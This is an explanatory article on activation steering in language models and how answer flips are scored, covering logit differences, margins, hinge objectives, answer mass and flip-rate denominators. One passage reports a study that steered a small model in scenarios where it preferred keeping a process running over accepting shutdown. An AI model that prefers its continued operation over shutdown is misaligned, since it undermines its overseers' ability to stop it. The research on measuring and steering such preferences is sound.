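# Measuring steering by answer flips: margins, faithfulness penalties and the pitfalls of the metric

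## What it means to steer a model from one answer token to another

Activation steering changes a language model's output by editing the numbers it computes as it runs. The weights, which training has set, don't change, so an operator can apply the edit to one prompt and drop it for the next. In much of the early work, according to the short history in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), researchers built the edit by running a model on two opposing prompts and taking the difference between its internal states. In one example from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), researchers subtracted the internal state for "Hate" from the one for "Love", multiplied the result by 5 and added it at layer 6. The edit changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from "you are a liar" to "you are the best person in my life".

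The change there is obvious, but putting a number on it takes judgement, so many experiments use a narrower test. The experimenter chooses two possible next words in advance, one correct and one wrong, and measures whether the edit changes which one the model scores higher.

### From a prompt to probabilities

Almost all current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary). A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a residual stream. Each layer reads the running vector at a token position, computes an update and adds it back. Attention blocks, made up of many small units called attention heads,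 carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Feed-forward blocks (or MLPs) work on each position separately. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 48 layers and a vector of 1,600 numbers at every position. "Activation" means any of these intermediate vectors, whether the running total or one block's update.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position of the prompt and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one number per token, the token's logit. Logits can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

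p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Every probability is positive, and they sum to 1.

Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels between top and bottom. A single logit therefore means little by itself; Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that its baseline is arbitrary. The gap between two logits does carry information. Divide the softmax formula for a token c by the formula for a token w, and the sum drops out:

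p(c) / p(w) = exp(z(c) − z(w))

So a gap of 2 makes one token about 7.4 times as probable as the other, whatever the logits of the remaining tokens.

### Editing an activation

An edit replaces an activation h with an altered vector h′ partway through this computation, and the later layers then run on h′ as they would on any other input. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, who trained edits specifically to flip answers, write the two common forms like this:

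- additive: h′ = h + βv
- multiplicative: h′ = h(1 + βα)

The additive form uses a vector v of the same length as h, and the multiplicative form uses a single number α. The steering strength β scales the edit in both.

If h is (2, −1) and v is (0.5, 1), the additive edit gives (2.5, 0) at β = 1 and (1.5, −2) at β = −1. The additive edit can move the activation in any direction. The multiplicative edit with α = 0.5 gives (3, −1.5) at β = 1 and (1, −0.5) at β = −1. It only rescales h, and reverses it only when βα falls below −1. At β = 0 both edits leave the model unchanged.

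A negative strength reverses the change to the activation, but it may not reverse the change in the output because the later layers are not linear. Experimenters therefore have to measure its effect. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a study of models that go along with a user's mistake, the researchers computed a vector by averaging the difference between activations on prompts with and without an incorrect suggestion from the user. They used results on a separate development set to choose both the sign and the size of β, rather than assuming that subtracting the vector would help the model resist the suggestion.

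Steering strengths are hard to compare across studies. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) keeps that range. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) goes as far as 20 in each direction, with positive values pushing toward "yes" and negative values toward "no". A strength of 20 on a short vector may well be a smaller push than 1.5 on a long one. Conventions also differ. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, rescale a single attention head by a factor, so 1 means no edit rather than 0. Their most successful setting was −0.7, which corresponds to βα = −1.7 in the notation above.

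### The answer pair, the logit difference and the flip

Each test item has a prompt and an answer pair, two possible next tokens that the experimenter labels correct and wrong. The logit difference is the model's logit for the correct token minus its logit for the wrong token. When it is positive, the model gives the correct token a higher probability than the wrong one.

A flip occurs when an edit changes the sign of the logit difference. Moving the difference from −2 to 0.1 is a flip, but moving it from −2 to −0.1 or from 1 to 6 is not. Flips can go in either direction, and some experimenters want the same edit to produce both, favouring the correct token at positive strength and the wrong token at negative strength.

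Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, but they trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They prefer it partly because a transformer's layers add their outputs together and the logits are close to a linear function of the final vector, so each component adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference. Subtraction also cancels influences that raise both tokens equally. For example, a component that only makes names more likely as the next word raises the logits of both names in the pair and leaves the difference unchanged.

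### Two standard tasks

In a country-capital conflict, the prompt makes a false statement that contradicts a fact the model learned in training. In Stoehr and colleagues' version, the prompt reads "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:" and the answer pair is Berlin (correct) and Paris (wrong). The format comes from Yu and colleagues, who paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to get 62,992 prompts. On these, the openly available model Pythia-1.4b produced the city from the prompt 26% of the time and the memorised capital 43% of the time. After Yu and colleagues rescaled one attention head, the figures were about 86% and 4%.

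The label "correct" is partly a convention here. Berlin is the true answer, but a user who puts an updated fact into a prompt wants the model to follow the prompt. The model's starting preference is also rather fragile. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) repeated the task on 31 models and found that larger models tend to give the memorised answer more often, with wide variation between model families. Rewording the question alone could shift the share of memorised answers by 80 percentage points or more. A flip is relative to the unedited model's preference, so the same edit might cause a flip under one wording and not under another.

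Indirect object identification tests whether a model can work out who received something. The prompt is "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to", and the answer pair is Anne (correct) and Tom (wrong). Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), along with a simple procedure that solves it, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. They tested GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on 100,000 such sentences. The logit difference between the correct and wrong names averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. For that model, nearly every possible flip on this task therefore turns a right answer into a wrong one, whereas the capital task allows flips in both directions. Both tasks are still used, for example in *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), which has a Germany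 prompt and a Mary-and-John prompt, each with a version in which a false sentence comes first.

Both tasks need single-token answers. A model assigns logits to individual tokens at each position, so a name that the tokenizer splits into three tokens has no logit of its own. Comparing only the first tokens can fail, because if "San José" and "San Salvador" both began with the token "San", their logit difference would be zero after any edit. With single-token answers, one pass through the model is enough to score an item, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives this ease of scoring as one reason for choosing indirect object identification.

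Some studies also test answers longer than one token. Yu and colleagues had the model write a full sentence and looked for either city in it. Fouilhé and colleagues also scored whole city names by their log-probability, and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read values from bar charts, does the same for multi-token numbers by adding the log-probabilities of their tokens. This sum combines several predictions, and longer answers add more negative terms, so it is a less direct measure than the gap between two logits. Using only single-token answers limits coverage, because the tokenizer determines which capitals and names can be tested.

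### Why researchers run the test

Some researchers want to use steering to control a model. Yu and colleagues describe an operator who may want a model to ignore its prompt when an attacker has planted false text there, but to follow its prompt when a user supplies new or personal information. An edit made at run time could be switched on or off as needed. Tan and colleagues use answer pairs to measure broader traits, such as sycophancy. They give a chat model a question with two options, labelled A and B, and compare the logit of the letter whose option expresses the trait with the logit of the other letter. This comparison is a proxy for behaviour that would take far longer to assess in free text.

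Others want to check a claim about which internal parts produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Their analysis suggested that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step. If so, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. They suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the output became "Sacramento". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) takes this to indicate that the model uses the intermediate step to reach its answer.

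Heimersheim and Nanda divide this kind of work into two stages, exploratory and confirmatory. They write mainly about activation patching, which overwrites activations with ones saved from a run on a different prompt. In exploratory work, researchers edit one component after another to see which matter. In confirmatory work, they test an existing hypothesis that a particular set of components accounts for the behaviour.

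The standard of success depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to control the output can accept an edit that works through an unexpected mechanism, provided the output is right and nothing else suffers. But a flip alone cannot establish which mechanism produces the answer, because, as Stoehr and colleagues caution, edits at other places in the model may be just as effective.

### A four-token example

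This example uses an invented model with a vocabulary of four tokens, so the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and the answer pair is Warsaw (correct) and London (wrong).

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logit after Edit A | Logit after Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | 3 | −4 |
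| London | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | 1 | −6 |
| "the" | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | 2 | 8 |
| "Poland" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, about 31.19, gives the probabilities. Before any edit, the logit difference is 1 − 3 = −2, which makes London about 7.4 times as probable as Warsaw. Edit A and Edit B are two separate changes to the model's activations. Edit A produces the logits 3, 1, 2 and 0, in the order of the table, and Edit B produces −4, −6, 8 and 0.

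## Ways to score a flip, and what each score hides

Both edits raise the logit difference from −2 to +2, which is 3 − 1 for Edit A and −4 − (−6) for Edit B. By the definition of a flip, they are equally successful. But after Edit A the most probable next token is "Warsaw", at 0.644, while after Edit B it is "the", at more than 0.999, and "Warsaw" has a probability of about six in a million.

| Score | Before | After Edit A | After Edit B |
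|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Flip | | yes | yes |
| Log odds ratio | | 4 | 4 |
| Probability difference | −0.557 | 0.557 | 0.000005 |
| Answer mass | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.000007 |
| Top token | London | Warsaw | "the" |

### Answer mass and the top token

Answer mass is the total probability of the two answer tokens, M = p(c) + p(w). The logit difference (LD) determines how the two answers share that total:

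p(c) = M / (1 + exp(−LD))

With LD = 2, Warsaw gets 88% of whatever mass there is. That is 88% of 0.73 after Edit A and 88% of almost nothing after Edit B. No score computed from the logit difference alone can tell these cases apart, so experimenters have to measure M as well. (Preference and utility log-odds make a similar separation on a logarithmic scale.)

Some studies make answer mass a condition of success. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, gave a small model simulated scenarios with two lettered options, one accepting a shutdown and one keeping the process running. When the model preferred to keep running, the procedure tried five steering strengths in increasing order and accepted the first that switched the preference, provided that the answer mass stayed at 0.5 or more and fell by no more than 0.02. Edit A would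 pass this test and Edit B would fail it. The procedure changed the answer in only two of 96 held-out shutdown scenarios, and in each of those under only one of the two option orders. The answer-mass condition may not be the main reason for so few changes, since a classifier also decided which prompts the procedure could steer.

A stricter criterion than beating the other answer is beating every other token:

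top-token success = 1 if z′(c) > z′(k) for every other token k in the vocabulary, otherwise 0

Here z′ is a logit after the edit. If the model always outputs its most probable token, this criterion determines the word a reader sees. But it can be too strict, because an edit could reverse the order of the two answers and still score zero if a line break or "the" already outranked both of them before the edit.

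Tan and colleagues justify comparing only two tokens by reporting that, with their multiple-choice prompts, A and B consistently had the two highest logits. This is a good reason for such prompts, but it needs rechecking at each steering strength, because after an edit like edit B, those tokens would no longer have the two highest logits.

Other experiments compare more than two answers but not the whole vocabulary. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) counts a success when the correct option has the highest logit of the four options. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the logits of ten confidence classes, such as "Highly likely". One of its scores is the share of trials in which the top class changes. This score counts a change to any class, so a high value need not mean that the edit produced the intended answer.

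When there are more than two possible answers, steering a model away from a wrong answer may move it to another wrong one. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered models that had to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking for clarification and declining. On 87 items where Qwen3-8B called a tool but should have declined, steering moved 52 away from the tool call, 38 to declining and 14 to another wrong action. Another method, which adjusted the output scores, had nearly the same net gain, but only 64% of the items it moved reached the right action, against 73% for steering. A test with two answers cannot detect this kind of miss because it has only one wrong answer.

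### The flip rate and its denominator

The flip rate is a simple proportion:

flip rate = (eligible items whose logit difference changes sign) / (eligible items)

Most of the trouble with a flip rate comes from choosing which items are eligible. An experimenter might include every item, only those the model first got wrong, or only those it got right. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses questions the model initially answered correctly, and steers the "yes" items toward "no" and the "no" items toward "yes". Its comparison with random directions uses 50 test questions, including some the model had got wrong. The two flip rates have different denominators, so some of the gap between them could come from the items rather than the direction, though only a large difference in the items could explain a large gap.

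The invented counts below show how much the choice of score can matter. Suppose a model answers 1,000 items, 900 of them correctly, and an edit is meant to push it toward the correct answer.

| | Right after edit | Wrong after edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right before | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| Total | 845 | 155 | 1,000 |

The 80% flip rate among items that started wrong hides a drop in overall accuracy from 90% to 84.5%. Among all items, the flip rate is 21.5%, and most of those flips change a right answer to a wrong one.

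Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out the general relation. The setting there is an extra model call that revises an answer, not steering, but the arithmetic applies to any before-and-after comparison on the same items. Let a be the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that become right, and k the share of right answers that become wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ak

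In the table, the change in accuracy is 0.1 × 0.80 − 0.9 × 0.15 = −0.055. The edit improves accuracy only if r, the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, is greater than k × a/(1 − a), where k is the fraction of right answers it breaks and a is the initial accuracy. At 90% initial accuracy, a/(1 − a) is 9, so an edit that breaks 15% of the right answers would need to correct 135% of the wrong ones, which is impossible. On indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small starts at 99.3% accuracy, a/(1 − a) is about 142.

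A net gain can hide large changes in both directions. In one of Li and Li's experiments, steering the model Phi-3.5 gave a net gain of 55 correct decisions. It also broke 52 of the 93 initially correct decisions that the edit touched, so it must have corrected 107. Li and Li report the damage both as a share of the touched decisions and as a share of all initially correct ones. The second figure is always lower when a classifier keeps the edit away from most inputs. It is the right figure for judging the whole system, but the first matters to someone whose prompt triggers the edit.

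Accuracy before and after is not enough to fill in the table. In a published test that Reitich discusses, GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 arithmetic problems and went from 191 right to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the revision could have corrected anywhere from none to nine of them and broken between 8 and 17 others. Researchers need to log the result for each item, which takes almost no extra work.

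A flip rate also depends on how many items were close to a tie. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) changed the order of multiple-choice options and recorded which answers changed. When an item that flipped was compared with one that did not, the flipped item had the smaller gap between its two leading options about 85% of the time, in the median case. I expect weak edits to activations to behave in much the same way, though these flips came from reordering options.

 

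An edit that shifts the model's preference between answers only slightly can have a high flip rate on near-ties, but it would score close to zero on items where the model starts with a strong preference.

### The mean logit difference and the odds ratio

Averaging the change in logit difference avoids the all-or-nothing threshold:

mean change = (1/N) Σ [LD′(x) − LD(x)]

LD and LD′ are the values before and after the edit, and the sum runs over N items. This average and the flip rate can rank two edits in opposite orders. Suppose ten items all start at −1. An edit that adds 0.9 to every item has a mean change of 0.9 and flips nothing. An edit that adds 1.1 to two items and leaves the rest unchanged has a mean change of 0.22 but a flip rate of 20%.

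Whether a threshold or a continuous score is preferable depends on the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a threshold can make one contributor look decisive because it came last, when several others had already moved the model most of the way. They advise continuous scores for finding the parts of a model that matter. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers a continuous score, the fraction by which an edit reduces the original logit difference. On a typical name item in GPT-2 small, where the difference starts near 3.5, a 60% reduction leaves it at 1.4. The correct name is still about four times as probable as the wrong one, so the edit does not count as a flip.

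But the mean gives as much credit for moving an item's margin from 6 to 12 as for moving one from −3 to 3, even though the first change is of little use to someone who wants a different output. A hinge score limits this problem by giving no further credit beyond a set margin.

The odds ratio looks like a separate measure, but its logarithm is the change in logit difference under another name. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, use it to compare methods for finding directions to edit. One task asks whether "The author near the senators" continues with "is" or "are". If o is the token that fits the original sentence and t is the token the edit aims for, the score is

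log odds ratio = log { [p′(t)/p′(o)] / [p(t)/p(o)] }

Each ratio of probabilities equals the exponential of a gap between two logits, by the softmax formula, so taking the logarithm leaves the change in that gap, [z′(t) − z′(o)] − [z(t) − z(o)]. An item with a score of 4 flips if its gap starts at −2 but not if it starts at −5. The score does not depend on answer mass.

Arora and colleagues also found that a high score can reflect the power of the method used to find the direction. Distributed alignment search trains a direction to make the target token as probable as possible. On Pythia-1b it scored 10.74, which means it multiplied the odds by about 46,000. The direction from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained only to read the grammatical feature from the activations, scored 3.66, and a random direction scored 0.03.

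A control task then replaced the real answers with arbitrary ones, so that the edit had to switch the model between " dog" and " give". After subtracting the score on this task, the trained search dropped to 3.34, while the probe stood at 4.24. Most of the search's advantage came from its ability to produce whatever output it was trained to produce, which is useful for controlling the model but poor evidence about how the model handles grammar.

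### How reliable the shift is from input to input

An average also hides how often an edit pushes the wrong way. Tan and colleagues studied this with 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a chat model's personality, opinions and attitudes to risk. They used 40% of each dataset to build a steering vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. To build the vector, they took the activation at the answer letter for the trait, subtracted the activation at the other letter, and averaged the differences. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt, at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

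Their score, steerability, is a slope. They measured the mean logit difference m at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line by least squares. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares sum to 7, the slope reduces to

steerability = (1/7) Σ β m(β)

A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds about two logits in favour of the trait. A negative slope means that steering moves the model away from the trait. The term for β = 0 vanishes, so the model's starting preference doesn't affect the score. An item that starts at −5 with a slope of 2 reaches only −2 at the highest strength and never flips, while one that starts at −0.5 with a slope of 0.6 flips before β reaches 1.

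Tan and colleagues also computed the slope for individual inputs and found a wide spread within every dataset, including negative values. The slopes clustered around one value on some datasets but formed two separate groups on others, such as one about short-sighted preferences for reward. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of these behaviours with the same Llama model. They compared the logit difference with and without steering, at a strength of 1. Steering moved the logit difference the wrong way for about a third of all items, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to build the vectors. All seven had a positive effect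 on average, but none clearly solved the problem.

The flip rate misses items that move the wrong way but keep their answer, such as one whose margin falls from 5 to 4. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* therefore reports the average effect, the share of items that move backwards and the slope separately.

Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues had randomised which option stood for the trait, whether the options were A and B or "Yes" and "No". Even so, the vectors often worked better when one particular letter or word stood for the trait. Steering was stronger toward B on a dataset about accepting a new, neutral goal, and stronger toward A on one about a model's awareness of being a language model. Steering generally favoured "Yes" over "No", but it did not consistently favour either letter.

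This bias is in how far the edit moves the model, not in where the model starts, so correcting for the model's ordinary preference for a letter does not remove it. Experimenters can at least report results separately for each arrangement. In some datasets these factors explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

Datasets ranked similarly by steerability in the two models (rank correlation 0.77), and Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This shows which behaviours are easier to steer, but it would be risky to infer that a method that works on one model will work on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that many models showed no improvement and some got worse.

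A straight line can also be a poor summary of how a model responds to steering. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that the probability of most target tokens rises with steering strength, peaks and then falls. Tan and colleagues checked that their overall trends held across different ranges of strengths, but a slope fitted to logit differences doesn't show whether both answers have begun to lose probability to other tokens.

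### Logit difference against probability

The probability difference does respond to lost answer mass:

probability difference = p(c) − p(w)

The probability difference always lies between −1 and 1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports it alongside the logit difference for tasks where other tokens may take up much of the probability. It also extends to sets of answers. If a sentence says that a war began in 1732, the experimenter can add up the probabilities of all two-digit endings above 32 and subtract those of the other two-digit endings.

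The weakness of probability as a score is that the same change in logits can change it by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit might raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The scale is extremely compressed near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a prediction that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability rises by less than one point, though the change inside the model may be large. The paper favors the log-odds of a single token, log[p/(1 − p)], which rises by about 9.2 in that case. Log-odds also separate the two edits in the Warsaw example, where Warsaw's log-odds go from −2.35 to 0.59 under Edit A and to −12.0 under Edit B.

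Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of score changes a conclusion. They ran a model on a corrupted prompt, restored one part of its activations from a clean prompt, and measured how much of the original answer came back. In GPT-2 XL, they restored feed-forward blocks while the model completed factual statements, and compared the effect at the last token of the subject's name with the effect at the middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping in another subject, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large measured by probability, but 1.22 times as large measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two scores disagreed about which position mattered more.

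Zhang and Nanda also found that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In indirect object identification, GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to be detected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005 and the probability metric detected neither head, but the logit difference still detected both. They recommended the logit difference over probability and considered KL divergence, which compares the full output distributions, a reasonable alternative.

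They wanted to locate components, and the logit difference suits that purpose because changes that raise or lower both names' logits equally cancel out. When the logit difference is used to judge a steering edit, the same cancellation allows Edit B to pass.

In their guide from the following year, Heimersheim and Nanda still preferred logit difference but gave a similar warning. A corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions raises the logit difference. Pure flattening brings the difference up toward zero without crossing it, so it inflates the mean but produces no flips. Their table of metrics lists probability as free from this fault, which is true of the probability of the correct answer but not of the difference between two probabilities. Edit B improves the probability difference from −0.557 to about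 zero, half the improvement from Edit A, just by reducing the probability of London to almost nothing.

Later papers have used different scores. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several and chose the average logit difference, partly because the probabilities were too compressed to be useful. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses both logits and probabilities, since probabilities help show where an answer ranks in the whole vocabulary.

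Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the log-probability of each answer as well as the logit difference, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for flips in both directions. In the Warsaw example, this check is enough to show the problem with Edit B. The logit difference rises by 4, but the log-probability of Warsaw, which the edit was supposed to promote, falls from −2.4 to −12.0.

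## Margins: asking for more than a bare flip

An edit counts as a flip whether it puts Warsaw's logit 0.01 above London's or 5 above. With a lead of 0.01, rewording the prompt might reverse the answer, and a model that samples its output instead of always taking the top token would still produce "London" about as often as "Warsaw". A margin m requires the favoured token's logit to exceed the other's by at least m. With m = 1, the favoured token is at least 2.7 times as probable as the other, and with m = 10, at least 22,000 times as probable.

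### The two-sided hinge objective

Stoehr and colleagues train their edits to meet a margin in both directions. At strength +1 the edit should favour the correct token, and at strength −1 the same edit should favour the wrong one. If LD(+1) and LD(−1) are the logit differences at those two strengths, the shortfall on one item is

shortfall = max(0, m − LD(+1)) + max(0, m + LD(−1))

The first term is zero when LD(+1) is at least m. Otherwise it is the number of logits still missing. The second term does the same job with the sign reversed, because success at strength −1 means a logit difference of −m or lower. A function of this shape, sloping up to a point and flat beyond it, is a hinge. The effectiveness score is minus the average shortfall:

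E(m) = −(1/N) Σ shortfall(x)

The best possible score is 0, and there is no lower limit.

In the Warsaw example, Edit A raises the logit difference from −2 to +2. Suppose that reversing Edit A lowers it to −6. The shortfalls are then:

| | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Edit A | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

Edit B would get the same scores if its reversal also gave −6.

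With m = 0, gradient-based training can stop when the right answer is 0.01 ahead, because it changes an edit only while some item has a shortfall. An edit that made the two logits equal at both strengths would get a perfect score without flipping anything. With a positive m, that tie has a shortfall of 2m, and training continues until the lead reaches m at both strengths. This leaves some room for the lead to shrink on prompts outside the training set.

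Stoehr and colleagues set m = 0 for evaluation. The score then depends only on whether the two answers are in the right order and, if not, how far off they are. This choice also puts edits trained with margins of 0, 1, 10 and 100 on the same scale.

A margin of 100 is a strange requirement, since it asks for one token to be about 10^43 times as probable as the other. If no item reaches the margin, neither max ever returns zero, and the score becomes

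E(m) = −2m + (1/N) Σ [LD(+1) − LD(−1)]

Apart from the constant, this is an uncapped logit difference, so it still rewards larger leads on items that have already flipped. Only the other terms in the training objective then limit the edit. Stoehr and colleagues list a larger margin among the settings that move their learned scalars further from zero.

### What a score means without a baseline

With no edit, LD(+1) and LD(−1) both equal the original logit difference LD. At m = 0 the shortfall is then max(0, −LD) + max(0, LD), which is just the absolute value of LD. So the unedited model's score is

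E(0) = −(1/N) Σ |LD(x)|

A reported score is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score on the same prompts. Stoehr and colleagues report a score of −2.66 for activation scaling on country-capital prompts with an unfamiliar template, but give no score for the unedited model. The edit did almost nothing if the unedited gaps on those prompts averaged 2.7 logits, but it removed nearly three-quarters of the shortfall if they averaged 10.

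For indirect object identification, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 on the original sentences. A mean absolute value can't be smaller than the mean, so the unedited model would score −3.56 or lower, which gives a rough baseline. Dividing an edit's average shortfall by this baseline gives the fraction of the original shortfall that remains, which is easier to interpret than a number of logits.

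Very different patterns of failure can also produce the same average. Suppose two edits both score −1 on 100 items. One falls 20 logits short on five items and succeeds in both directions on the other 95, while the other falls one logit short on every item. Researchers can distinguish the two by reporting the share of items with no shortfall. They should also report results at strengths +1 and −1 separately, because an edit that works only at +1 can have the same average as one that works only at −1.

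Comparisons between models need more care, because the gaps that are normal for one model may be far larger than those of another. In an extreme case from image classifiers, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared an ordinarily trained network with one of the same architecture trained by defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a constant, here 100, during training and drops the division afterwards. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. A shortfall of 5 logits would be very large in the first and negligible in the second. Dividing by the no-edit baseline helps with this too, since multiplying every logit by a constant changes the shortfall and the baseline by the same factor.

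### Raising one token at the expense of another

The hinge stops rewarding a lead once it reaches m. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the same difference without a cap. They want to change a grammatical property in a model's activations, such as whether the subject is singular, without first training a classifier to find it. For "The key ___ on the table", the source token is "is" and the target token is "are". Their method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), repeatedly moves an activation h in the direction that most quickly raises the target's logit relative to the source's:

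h ← h + α∇[z(target) − z(source)]

The gradient ∇ lists how much the difference changes per unit change in each entry of h. Khorasani and colleagues took 30 steps with α = 1. If several tokens express the same property, such as "are" and "were", the method sums the logits in each set of such tokens and uses the difference between the sums.

They edit the final layer by default, where the calculation is simple. A token's logit there is the dot product of h with that token's output vector w, its row in the output matrix, plus a constant. The gradient is therefore the same at every step:

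d = w(target) − w(source)

Thirty steps of size 1 add 30d to the activation. This is an ordinary additive edit with v = d and a steering strength of 30, and it is the same for every prompt with the same two tokens. It raises the logit difference by 30‖d‖², where ‖d‖ is the length of d, whether the flip required 1 logit or 20. If d had length 1, the edit would multiply the odds by about 10^13.

Khorasani and colleagues prove that this direction is the best one for the purpose and compare it with raising the target's logit alone. Suppose the edit δ can have a length of at most ε. The proof has four steps:

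1. Adding δ to h changes each token's logit by w·δ. Subtracting the source's change from the target's shows that the logit difference changes by d·δ.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so d·δ is at most ε‖d‖.
3. An edit of length ε pointing along d reaches this limit.
4. By the same argument, the best edit for raising the target alone points along w(target). Its effect on the logit difference is ε‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and w(target).

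At an angle of 60 degrees, raising the target alone achieves half the possible gain. Past 90 degrees, it raises the source's logit more than the target's. For example, if the source's output vector is twice the target's, a push along the target's vector raises the source's logit by twice as much as the target's, and the model moves further from the intended answer.

As expected, the gradient of the logit difference is the best direction for changing that difference. The theorem's cosine is more useful because it measures how much is lost by ignoring the source token. This loss appeared in a test on subject–verb agreement, where HDMI's score for changing the property fell from 0.94 to 0.74 without the source term. But the theorem covers only two tokens at a linear final layer, and it doesn't limit how the optimal edit affects the rest of the vocabulary.

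### The shortest flip at the final layer

The same algebra gives the smallest edit that can reverse any answer pair. Let g be the number of logits by which the target trails. An edit closes the gap when d·δ = g, and by Cauchy–Schwarz the shortest edit that does so is

δ = g d / ‖d‖², with length g / ‖d‖

A slightly longer edit flips the answer, and requiring a margin of m raises the length to (g + m)/‖d‖. *DeepFool* (2015), a method for fooling image classifiers, uses the same geometry. For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest change that alters the decision is perpendicular to the boundary between them. For other classifiers, DeepFool makes a new linear approximation at each step and stops once the decision changes, whereas HDMI always takes 30 steps.

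An edit of this kind exists for any two tokens with different output vectors. It would work for "Berlin" and "Paris", and also for " dog" and " give", the arbitrary pair in the CausalGym control task. Algebra therefore guarantees a flip at the final layer if the edit can be long enough, so the flip is no evidence that the model represents capitals or grammatical number in any particular way. Tokens with similar output vectors need longer edits because d is short.

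The edit also changes the logit of every other token k, by

change in z(k) = (g + m) × [w(k)·d] / ‖d‖²

A third token's logit rises if its output vector has a larger dot product with the target's vector than with the source's. It stays the same only if its vector is at right angles to d. This side effect grows in proportion to g + m, so a larger margin makes it worse.

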